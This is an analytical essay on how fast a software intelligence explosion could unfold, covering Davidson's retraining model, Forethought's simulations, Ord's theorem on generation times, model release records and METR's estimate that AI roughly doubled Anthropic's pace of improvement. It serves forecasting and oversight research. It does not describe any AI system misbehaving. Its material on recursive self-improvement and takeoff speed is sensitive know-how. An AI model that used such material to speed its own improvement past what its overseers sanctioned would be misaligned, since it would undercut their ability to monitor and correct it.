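The equal division of chips between research and training looks arbitrary and doesn't match actual spending. Transformer reports that AI companies use most of their research and development computation to produce data and do internal research, rather than for final training runs. But changing the division makes little difference. If only a fifth of the chips do the retraining and the rest do research, the equations give about 17 months instead of 15, because faster research makes up for most of the lost training.

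The choice of baseline matters more. Davidson's spreadsheet starts research at the same pace with and without retraining. But a developer who never had to retrain could also do research on the half of its chips otherwise used for training. If that doubled the starting pace, an explosion with N at 3 would take 2.5 months without retraining instead of 5, and the 16 months with retraining would be more than six times as long.

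The theoretical analysis relies on a different assumption, that a run needing half the computation finishes in half the time. Davidson warns that retraining could slow the explosion much more if developers can't divide the work among enough chips. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP is already large enough for chips to lose time waiting for data, and those losses get worse when the same chips share a smaller job. If halving the computation shortened training by only a third, it would take 1.7 doublings to halve the training time. The formula then becomes:

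doublings needed with retraining = N × (1 + p × doublings needed to halve training time)

With N at 5 and p at 0.3, that gives about 7.6 doublings, so the explosion takes about 50% longer.

Halving the training time may also use up more software progress because of how a software doubling is defined. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) defines a doubling as any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies. By that definition, a method that halves the computation for training is worth about two doublings, mostly because a developer can use it to train a more capable system. Using it to save time instead gives up most of that benefit. If halving the training time uses up one and a half to two doublings, the explosion takes 45% to 60% longer.

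These corrections lengthen the delay but don't change Davidson's main conclusion. That conclusion would fail if training time had a fixed minimum, because software in the model could not then become infinitely good by a finite date.

Transferring knowledge from older systems can shorten the takeoff. The theoretical analysis assumes that every new system needs a full training run, but developers can often reuse weights or train a successor on the old system's outputs. If that cut every run by 70%, the first run would take 30 days instead of 100, and with N at 3, the spreadsheet's total would fall from 16 months to 10. N would stay the same, because the 70% reduction is constant and the developer would still have to halve training time again each time the pace doubled.

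The spreadsheet keeps counting the original training towards the total, so it doesn't model training from scratch, despite the note's title. Training a new system from random weights for 100 days on half the chips would use only half as many operations as the original run. Methods would need to become twice as efficient for the new system to match the one it replaced. Ege Erdil made a version of the spreadsheet in which new models must start from scratch, which Davidson mentions without reporting its results.

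Finally, the analysis covers only research and training, but new systems also need data, practice tasks and testing. If AI must produce its own training data, as Forethought expects, and this takes a significant share of each generation, that work must also speed up, which uses up more of the efficiency gains. A stage that can't speed up would limit the pace however fast the others were. For example, if every new system needed two weeks of safety tests before it could take over the research, there could be no more than 26 generations a year.

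Some errors in the theoretical analysis make the delay look too long. It treats research and training as consecutive steps, but researchers can keep finding better methods while a system trains.

### Forethought's wider estimate

In August 2025, Forethought published a fuller estimate of how fast and how large a software intelligence explosion might be. It estimated about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at the recent rate, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical, and doubt that an explosion would improve methods more than tenfold.

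Forethought simulated the explosion many times, drawing three main quantities at random from these ranges:

| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up when AI takes over the research | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Software doublings for each doubling of total research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its limits | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times | 10¹¹ times |

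Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and r also determines N:

N = 1 ÷ (p × (1 − 1/r))

Davidson's estimate of 5 for N comes from setting r to 2.5 and p to 0.3, which gives 5.6. But an r of 2.5 is typical only among the cases in which progress accelerates. The overall median r is 1.2, which gives an N of 20 and a very gentle acceleration.

The evidence for the value of r is weak. Forethought started from an Epoch AI study of image recognition, which found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research. It raised the figure to 2.8 because better training methods also produce more capable systems, and then to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. It then lowered the figure to 3 because the computing power available for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have the easy ideas that larger hardware makes possible,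 and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen before AI took over the research. Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they allow almost any outcome from progress that soon slows to progress that accelerates extremely fast. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to this lack of strong evidence, and argues that earlier studies used flawed data and models.

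To account for retraining, Forethought replaced N with N + 1 and ran the simulation again:

| Outcome | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in a year or less | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years of progress in a year or less | 17% | 19% |
| At least 3 years of progress in 4 months or less | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years of progress in 4 months or less | 12% | 14% |

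Oddly, an extreme outcome is slightly more likely with retraining. The differences are small enough to be chance, but there is also a reason to expect them: developers in the model lengthen training again when progress slows, which makes the slowdown gentler. Retraining can't delay acceleration much because progress often accelerates little or not at all. In many of the simulations, it slows from the start. In others, it accelerates only briefly, because r falls steadily as software approaches its limits. At the median values, r drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits, measured in doublings.

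Forethought also tested a version in which AI takes over the research gradually over five years. The probability of at least ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%. Forethought attributes the increase to the more favourable values it used in that version for r and the distance to the limits, so the result doesn't show that a gradual start makes an explosion faster.

The August estimate is less reassuring about retraining than its table suggests. Forethought says the initial speed-up already takes training time into account, but one of the methods used to estimate it, a simple economic model that gives a factor of 15, has no term for training time. The simulation changes only what happens after the initial speed-up, so it can't reproduce the delay in Davidson's spreadsheet, which occurs because training is still slow when research suddenly becomes fast. Forethought assumes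 software had recently been doubling every three months. At the median speed-up of eight times, it would double every 11 days, and so almost nine times during a 100-day training run.

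## Why the length of each improvement cycle matters

In Davidson's formula, software becomes infinitely good within months, but only because training time keeps shrinking. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) showed that if every turn of Good's loop takes at least some fixed amount of time, ability can't reach infinity by any date, however large the gains, though it can still grow extremely fast.

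### Growth that reaches infinity

Models of an intelligence explosion often start from this equation:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast it is growing, k sets the starting pace, and r measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. (Forethought uses the letter r for a different quantity.) If r is 1, twice the ability means twice the speed of progress, so ability doubles at regular intervals. That is exponential growth. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before:

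length of a doubling = length of the previous doubling ÷ 2^(r − 1)

If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into 12 months. In Forethought's example of the researchers and their papers, they fit into eight months. This is singular growth, in which ability passes every finite level before a fixed date. Davidson's equation has the same form, with r = 1 + 1/N, so if N is 5, r is 1.2.

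In 1960, three researchers fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*). That date has now passed without the population becoming infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working on AI takeoff expects a real infinity. By such a date, some factor the model leaves out must have become dominant, but the model may still describe the preceding years well.

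Some growth is faster than exponential without being singular. If progress is proportional to A × log A, for example, ability can square at regular intervals forever, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularize the idea of a technological singularity, thought this more plausible than growth to infinity. Such cases are rare in continuous equations, where any r even slightly above 1 gives singular growth, but they are normal when improvement comes in steps.

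### Improvement in steps

An AI system can't help with research until it is finished. Ord compares this to the feedback howl from a microphone placed too near a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get from the loudspeaker to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to matter, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

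Let Aₙ be the system's ability after n turns of the loop, and let Tₙ be the time the nth turn takes. Ord calls Tₙ the generation time. Growth is then singular if and only if both of these hold:

1. T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
2. Aₙ grows without bound as n increases.

Growth can be singular, meaning that ability becomes infinite by a finite date, only if the lengths of the improvement cycles add up to a finite total and ability has no ceiling. If the total is infinite, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability on that date is finite. If ability has a ceiling, extra cycles can't take it past that ceiling.

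If both conditions hold and the times add up to four years, ability passes every level within those four years. For example, because ability grows without bound, some turn of the loop, perhaps the thousandth, reaches a billion times the starting level. That turn finishes before the four years are up, because the later turns also need some of the time. The same reasoning applies to any other level.

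Both conditions must hold. The gains can be small, since ability grows without bound even if each cycle adds only 1.

### Three examples

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a singular case in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. Suppose AI researchers take over the work of improving them, and run on the computers they improve. Each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long:

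2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After 20 doublings, two minutes of the four years remain, and the researchers must design, manufacture and install the next generation of chips in one minute. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the total time can be finite even if the speed-up isn't exponential. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the total is about 3.3 years, though it is infinite if the nth generation is only n times as fast.

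In the second example, every turn takes a year and raises ability from A to A + A²:

| Year | Ability at the end (start = 1) | Generation time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 42 | 12 months | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 12 months | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 12 months | 1.1 months |

The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year. If ability is instead updated once a year, it only doubles in the first year and remains finite at every later date, though it soon grows far faster than exponentially.

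In the third example, each cycle doubles ability, but no cycle can take less than one month. The first four cycles take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes one month. If cycle times had kept halving, ability would have reached infinity after 24 months. Instead, it is 32 times its starting level by then and keeps doubling every month, which multiplies it by 2¹², or about 4,000, each year.

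How fast takeoff is in such a case depends on the minimum:

| Shortest possible cycle | Growth per year if each cycle doubles ability |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times |
| 3 months | 16 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times |
| 2 weeks | 67 million times |

None of these is singular. Hawkins said that runaway improvement would never happen because machines need training. If "runaway" means singular, the theorem supports him, since any minimum training time rules it out. But a minimum of two weeks would still allow a fast takeoff.

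Singular growth can also be very slow. Ord contrasts two processes to show how sharp the line between singular and non-singular growth is, but putting dates on them shows how little that distinction reveals about speed. Suppose both start with an ability of 1 and a first turn of one year. In the first process, the nth turn takes 1/n of a year and multiplies ability by 2 to the power of its current level. This growth isn't singular, yet ability reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds 1/n to ability. This growth is singular, but ability is only about 70 after 50 years and takes about a century to reach infinity.

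### Doubling time and the choice of measure

The last column of the first table gives the doubling time, a common measure of AI progress. It combines the length of a cycle with its gain:

doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(ability after the cycle ÷ ability before it)

A loop that doubles ability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. In the table, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at a year. Growth with a shrinking doubling time is therefore faster than exponential, but not necessarily singular.

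Cycle length also affects how well people can respond. In the fourth year of that example, nothing changes for 12 months, and then a system 43 times as able arrives. With monthly cycles and the same growth over the year, people would see a dozen intermediate systems and could learn from what went wrong with the weaker ones.

The choice of measure affects doubling times too. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The choice of scale therefore affects whether growth counts as exponential, but it usually doesn't affect whether growth is singular, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm.

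Some measures of AI progress can become infinite when a system has merely become reliable at a set of tasks. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right makes one mistake per 100 tasks, at 99.9% it makes one per 1,000, and at 100% the gap between mistakes is infinite. Ord thinks METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete, behave somewhat like this. Growth in efficiency, the quantity that grows in Davidson's model, may also mean less than it seems to, because even unlimited computing power might not help much with work whose results nobody knows how to score.

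### Loops from seconds to decades

Whether generation times can approach zero depends on which loop is doing the work. Ord lists several ways in which AI could improve AI, and their lengths differ enormously:

- A system can rewrite its scaffold, the surrounding program that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds.
- Improving pretraining takes months, because a new model has to go through it.
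- Replacing the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* puts the loops in the same order. Software has the shortest delays, mainly from training new models, and chip production has the longest, because it requires new factories.

The fastest loops probably can't produce an intelligence explosion on their own. A model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may find some good improvements, but Ord expects the gains to run out because the model itself stays the same. The slower loops can speed up, perhaps by a large factor, but each seems likely to have some minimum length.

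Other improvement cycles may require experience of events that haven't happened yet. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that even a superintelligent system might start work like an exceptionally bright new graduate. It might need six months to 20 years to become as good as a senior employee, depending on the job.

If generation time has a minimum and each cycle raises ability by the same proportion, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

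1. People do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at its usual pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and cycles get shorter. Growth is faster than exponential in this phase.
3. Cycles reach their minimum length, and ability grows exponentially again, but much faster than before.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The ceiling could be lower than the highest intelligence physically possible. It could come from the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or from a lack of training data on some subjects.

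The third phase is the least certain. It requires that gains per cycle don't shrink after cycles have stopped getting shorter, but in Forethought's simulations the returns to research fall steadily as software nears its limits. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, adds that a larger gain in one generation needn't shorten the next, and that checking new systems may take more resources. If gains shrink before cycles reach their minimum length, growth could go straight from the second phase to the fourth.

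### How knowledge transfer changes the cycle

In the earlier example of distillation, the old system's help cuts the training time of a useful successor from 150 days to 60, and the successor needs 50 of those 60 days to learn what the old system didn't know. If each generation is twice as able as the last, the shorter cycle raises the growth in ability from about fivefold a year to about 68-fold.

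The developer could instead keep the 150-day cycle and spend the 90 days it saved on new learning, giving the successor 140 days of new learning instead of 50. If each 60-day cycle doubles ability, the successor would have to be 5.7 times as able as its predecessor to match that pace. Halving the length of a cycle speeds up improvement as much as squaring the gain from each cycle, so shorter cycles are the better use of the time unless long training is unusually productive. Steps that take a fixed amount of time favor longer cycles, since three weeks of testing would add 35% to a 60-day cycle but only 14% to a 150-day one.

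This kind of transfer speeds up growth, but it doesn't determine whether growth is singular. Cutting every cycle by 70% reduces a total of four years to 1.2 years but leaves an infinite total infinite. Transfer could make an infinite total finite only by saving an ever larger share of each cycle, until almost nothing remained. It can't do that while each cycle still needs 50 days of new learning. Better training methods might shorten those 50 days, but they would have to keep doing so without limit.

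### When cycles overlap

The length of a cycle can be hard to determine because laboratories start training new systems before earlier ones are finished. Suppose a laboratory starts a six-month training run every month. A new model appears every month because six runs overlap at any time, but the generation time is six to seven months. A training method discovered today has to wait up to a month for the next run to start, and that run takes another six months to produce a model.

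Ord borrows the term "generation time" partly from biology, where it means the average age of parents when their children are born. This average makes sense even though human generations overlap. The theorem, however, requires a definite sequence of cycles, and Ord accepts that some AI loops won't have clear generations.

If every discovery takes at least a week to start speeding up research, progress in any finite period stays finite, even when projects overlap. All the research in a given week then relies on discoveries made before that week. Those discoveries have produced only finite ability, so the week's progress is also finite. The same is true of every later week.

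Li and colleagues proved a result of this kind in October 2026, in a follow-up that cites Ord. In their model, better software speeds up research only after a fixed delay, and any delay at all prevents singular growth. They illustrate this with an r of about 1.39 and software that at first improves at a rate of one doubling every 4.5 months. Without a delay, the software becomes infinitely good after about 17 months. With a three-month delay, their equation gives software that is about 11 times as good as it was at the start after 17 months, about 50 times as good after two years and roughly 5,000 times as good after three. In the long run, that multiple squares about every 6.4 months.

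This is more explosive than Ord's third phase, because each cycle brings a larger gain than the last. A one-season delay greatly changes the first two years but has fairly little effect on the eventual outcome.

Li and colleagues warn that their proof doesn't cover a system that also has some instant form of feedback. No feedback is instant in practice, but a loop that takes seconds comes close. If a model could keep improving itself indefinitely by rewriting its scaffold, the months needed for pretraining would hardly slow it down. Takeoff speed therefore depends on whether Ord is right that such loops soon run out of improvements.

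### What measurements could reveal

Whether growth is singular depends on infinitely many cycles, and nobody will ever observe more than a few. If a laboratory's last four cycles took 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, the record fits both endless halving and a minimum cycle length of one month. Rising growth rates don't show that growth is singular either. Ability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after is growing faster than exponentially. If that pattern continues, ability will be about 310 times higher after a year, but it will never become infinite.

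Even telling acceleration from steady growth can take a long time. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it happens and already knows both the starting pace and the exact amount of acceleration to look for. The observer must decide between steady and accelerating growth with at most a 5% chance of error. In their model without delays, the results depend on the size of the improvements:

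| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time taken | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

Real observers would probably need longer, because they see only the models and results that a company chooses to release.

A forecaster may not care about any of this, because the useful questions are about finite gains. Ord largely accepts the point. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview recorded shortly before the paper came out, Ord said the exact shape of the curve may not matter if ability levels off not far above its current level. Whether ability doubles every week or every decade matters a great deal, and the theory often provides little information about that. Ord considers an intelligence explosion unlikely but credible, and the paper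 warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up, without an explosion, would produce ten years of progress every year.

Generation time is more useful to forecasters than the theorem because they could measure it. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The rules would need to define the term carefully, because a laboratory that reported only the gap between releases could halve its figure by starting runs twice as often. The time from the discovery of a method to when a system trained with it starts doing research would be harder to manipulate, and would also cover systems that the company never releases. If that time fell from 150 days to 60 and the gain per cycle held steady, ability would be doubling two and a half times as often, though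 this wouldn't show whether a singularity was possible.

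## How quickly generations follow one another now

Hawkins's argument assumes that developers can't make an AI system much better without building a new one. If they could, long training runs would matter less.

### Gains without new pretraining

Developers can get more out of a pretrained model without repeating pretraining. A better prompt can tell it to break a problem into stages, and tools such as a calculator or a web browser help it avoid mistakes. It can also use more computation on each question, by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts and choosing the best. These methods leave the weights unchanged, while fine-tuning changes them through further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples.

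Researchers compare such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training computation would have helped as much:

compute-equivalent gain = training computation needed to match the improved model without the improvement ÷ training computation actually used

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems alone and 54% with a calculator. If each tenfold increase in training computation adds 20 percentage points, matching the calculator's 14 points would take 10^(14/20), or about five, times as much training computation. The calculator's compute-equivalent gain on these problems is therefore about 5. On history questions it would be close to 1, where 1 means no improvement.

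In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson reported that a single improvement in prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding often produced a gain above 5 in a particular area, and sometimes above 20. Fine-tuning often took less than 1% of the original training computation. Many of these improvements needed only researchers with good ideas, not large experiments, so Davidson thought they could come much faster once AI supplied the ideas.

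Davidson compared a 10,000-fold gain in training efficiency to the step from GPT-2 to nearly GPT-4. About six fivefold gains, or three twentyfold ones, would multiply to that. But gains multiply fully only if they correct different mistakes. A calculator and an instruction to double-check the arithmetic, for example, correct mostly the same ones. This overlap supports Ord's view that such gains run out while the model itself stays the same. Once better prompts and tools have brought out what a model has learned, most of its remaining failures come from things it hasn't learned.

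Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the weights. DeepSeek's researchers used it to raise a pretrained model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%. This took 198 hours on 512 chips, about 4% of the chip time used for pretraining. Epoch AI later found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures of AI capability it examined. The speedup seemed to come from reasoning models, which developers train in a similar way.

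Hawkins's premise is wrong if it means that every large gain needs a system trained from scratch. The evidence better supports a weaker version, that the largest gains have needed new weights and therefore more training. Sometimes that training has taken days of reinforcement learning instead of months of pretraining. The evidence is strongest for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

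### What the release record shows

The dates on which developers release models are public, so they are the obvious place to look for the length of a generation. Here are some of the main releases from OpenAI and Google since 2023:

| Date | Model | New pretrained model or update? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | new |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | new |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | new |
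| May 2024 | GPT-4o | new |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | unclear |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | new |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | unclear |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | update |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | reportedly an update |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | new |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | reportedly an update |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | based on Gemini 3 Pro |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | reportedly new |
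| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | new |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (selected users only) | unclear |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | unclear |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | unclear |

OpenAI's new pretrained models in this list came out 14, 9, 14 and 5 months apart. The last gap is the shortest, but one short gap isn't enough to establish a trend.

Google released models even faster in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, counted Gemini 4 Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). Google can't have pretrained four leading models one after another in that time, so it must have developed them in parallel, derived some from others, or both. The same was probably true in early 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro came only ten weeks after Gemini 1.0.

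Names are also a poor guide to how big a step a model is. Reportedly, GPT-5.5 had a new base model and GPT-5 did not, although GPT-5 sounds like the bigger step. Models don't always come out in order of ability either. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview before Claude Opus 4.7, which scored lower on Anthropic's own index of capabilities.

Releases by different companies can make progress look faster still. *The November Revolution* (2026) recounts how xAI's Grok 4.1 took first place on a public leaderboard in November 2025 and lost it to Gemini 3 within a day. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days after that. These three models came from separate projects that had been running in parallel for months, so the days between their releases don't measure how long it takes to build a model.

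Release dates can also make a generation look too long, because a model may start doing research before the public can use it. OpenAI published a chart of how much its researchers spent on AI agents each day. Spending stayed around $150 to $165 per researcher until July 2026, then rose to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the model was helping with research for roughly six weeks before its release, and the generation, as Ord defines it, would end in July rather than September.

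### METR's study of Anthropic

The best public evidence on how much AI now speeds up the development of its successors comes from METR, which sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and AI use.

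METR's main measure was an index that combines scores from many tests, most of which have clear goals and answers that can be checked. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29. Other reasonable analyses of the data put the speed-up at between 1.1 and 2.9 times.

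The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Based on all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

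The acceleration is easier to see with access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's newer internal models continue to improve at the faster pace. This rules out the argument, which a sceptic could make from public models alone, that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and its pace was otherwise unchanged.

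The faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR considered growth in training computation, hiring, data and methods, and judged that faster growth in computation could not explain the change. It thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. For October 2026, it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called that figure very uncertain.

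Outsiders can't check much of this. A notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, which deserve some weight because it took no payment and had unusual access. For now, though, the public has to take METR's word for the reasons behind them.

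METR's estimate also can't show whether generations have become shorter. A gain of 29 points a year could come from two new models that each add 14.5 points, or from four that each add about 7. AI would have made each generation better in the first case, and made new generations arrive sooner in the second. Ord's theorem and Davidson's retraining model both depend on which is happening.

### How hard AI must be working to double the pace

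The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. The argument uses effective compute, which combines more training computation and better methods in one number. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it as how much more computation an earlier team would have needed to match the newer model using the methods the team had then, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. Doubling both the training computation and the efficiency of the methods quadruples effective compute.

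If better methods used to provide half the growth in effective compute, they must improve three times as fast to double total growth while training computation grows as before. If they used to provide two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast.

Researchers also need computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

pace of better methods ∝ √(research labour × computation for experiments)

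With no extra computation for experiments, making methods improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, given the uncertainty about METR's figures. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate for today to about ten times, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one day.

Cotra's result that ten times the labour only doubles the pace depends on assuming the square root, so it can't show that chips are now the main obstacle. Testing that assumption would require an independent measurement of labour.

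Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models speed them up about 12-fold. Such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own speedup. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also questioned a reported fourfold gain. A true fourfold speedup would mean that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee did four hours of work, including meetings, in each hour. The essay described such a speedup as very unlikely at the time.

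### What the developers report

Anthropic's own statements have moved towards METR's estimate. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

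In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company cautioned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than the measures of coding and experiments suggest.

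Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. This doesn't mean that each researcher had gained the equivalent of three colleagues, because an agent can spend a day on work that a person would have finished in an hour, or that nobody would have bothered to do.

The agents' performance was uneven in OpenAI's figures from November. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, they completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs models. *The Recursive Loop* gives an earlier example of their strength with training runs, in which OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex to debug its training runs and diagnose failures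 in its tests.

Performance on real work lags well behind performance on benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from such tests with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

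Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend a benchmark trend. It also somewhat weakens METR's estimate for Anthropic, because that estimate too relies on tests with clear goals. But agents that handle only short tasks can still speed up research a lot if researchers give them hundreds of such tasks a day.

### From measurement to forecast

Five days after METR's findings came out, the AI Futures Project used them to update its forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is roughly what we would get if the pace of progress had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the doubling, because 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The result surprised the group, because less than three months earlier even its most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speedup that large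 by November below 4%.

The group then forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. By this it means AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Different methods gave different dates:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, limited to simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
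| Extending recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

All the forecasters in the update now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If both happened in 2027, less than a year would separate them.

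The agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on data from the same company. Three of the four also extend a recent trend, and METR has data on only about a year of faster progress. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. Their full model's forecasts moved later when they required it to match a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November.

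### The slowest stage

None of these figures shows how a leading developer divides its time among research, training and testing. METR looked for obstacles to progress and saw none that would stop it from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version.

Training is probably the longest stage in producing a new pretrained model. If training runs have lengthened as Epoch AI's trend implies, the longest now take about seven months, whereas GPT-6 Astra was released about six weeks after staff apparently first used it. Research may take longer in total, but much of it can happen while an earlier model trains. For an update to an existing model, training may take only days or weeks, and collecting data, building practice tasks or testing could easily take longer.

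The agents' success at checking training runs can save a limited amount of time. An agent that notices a fault overnight may prevent hours of wasted computation, but the run still has to complete the same number of steps. Reducing that number would take better training methods.
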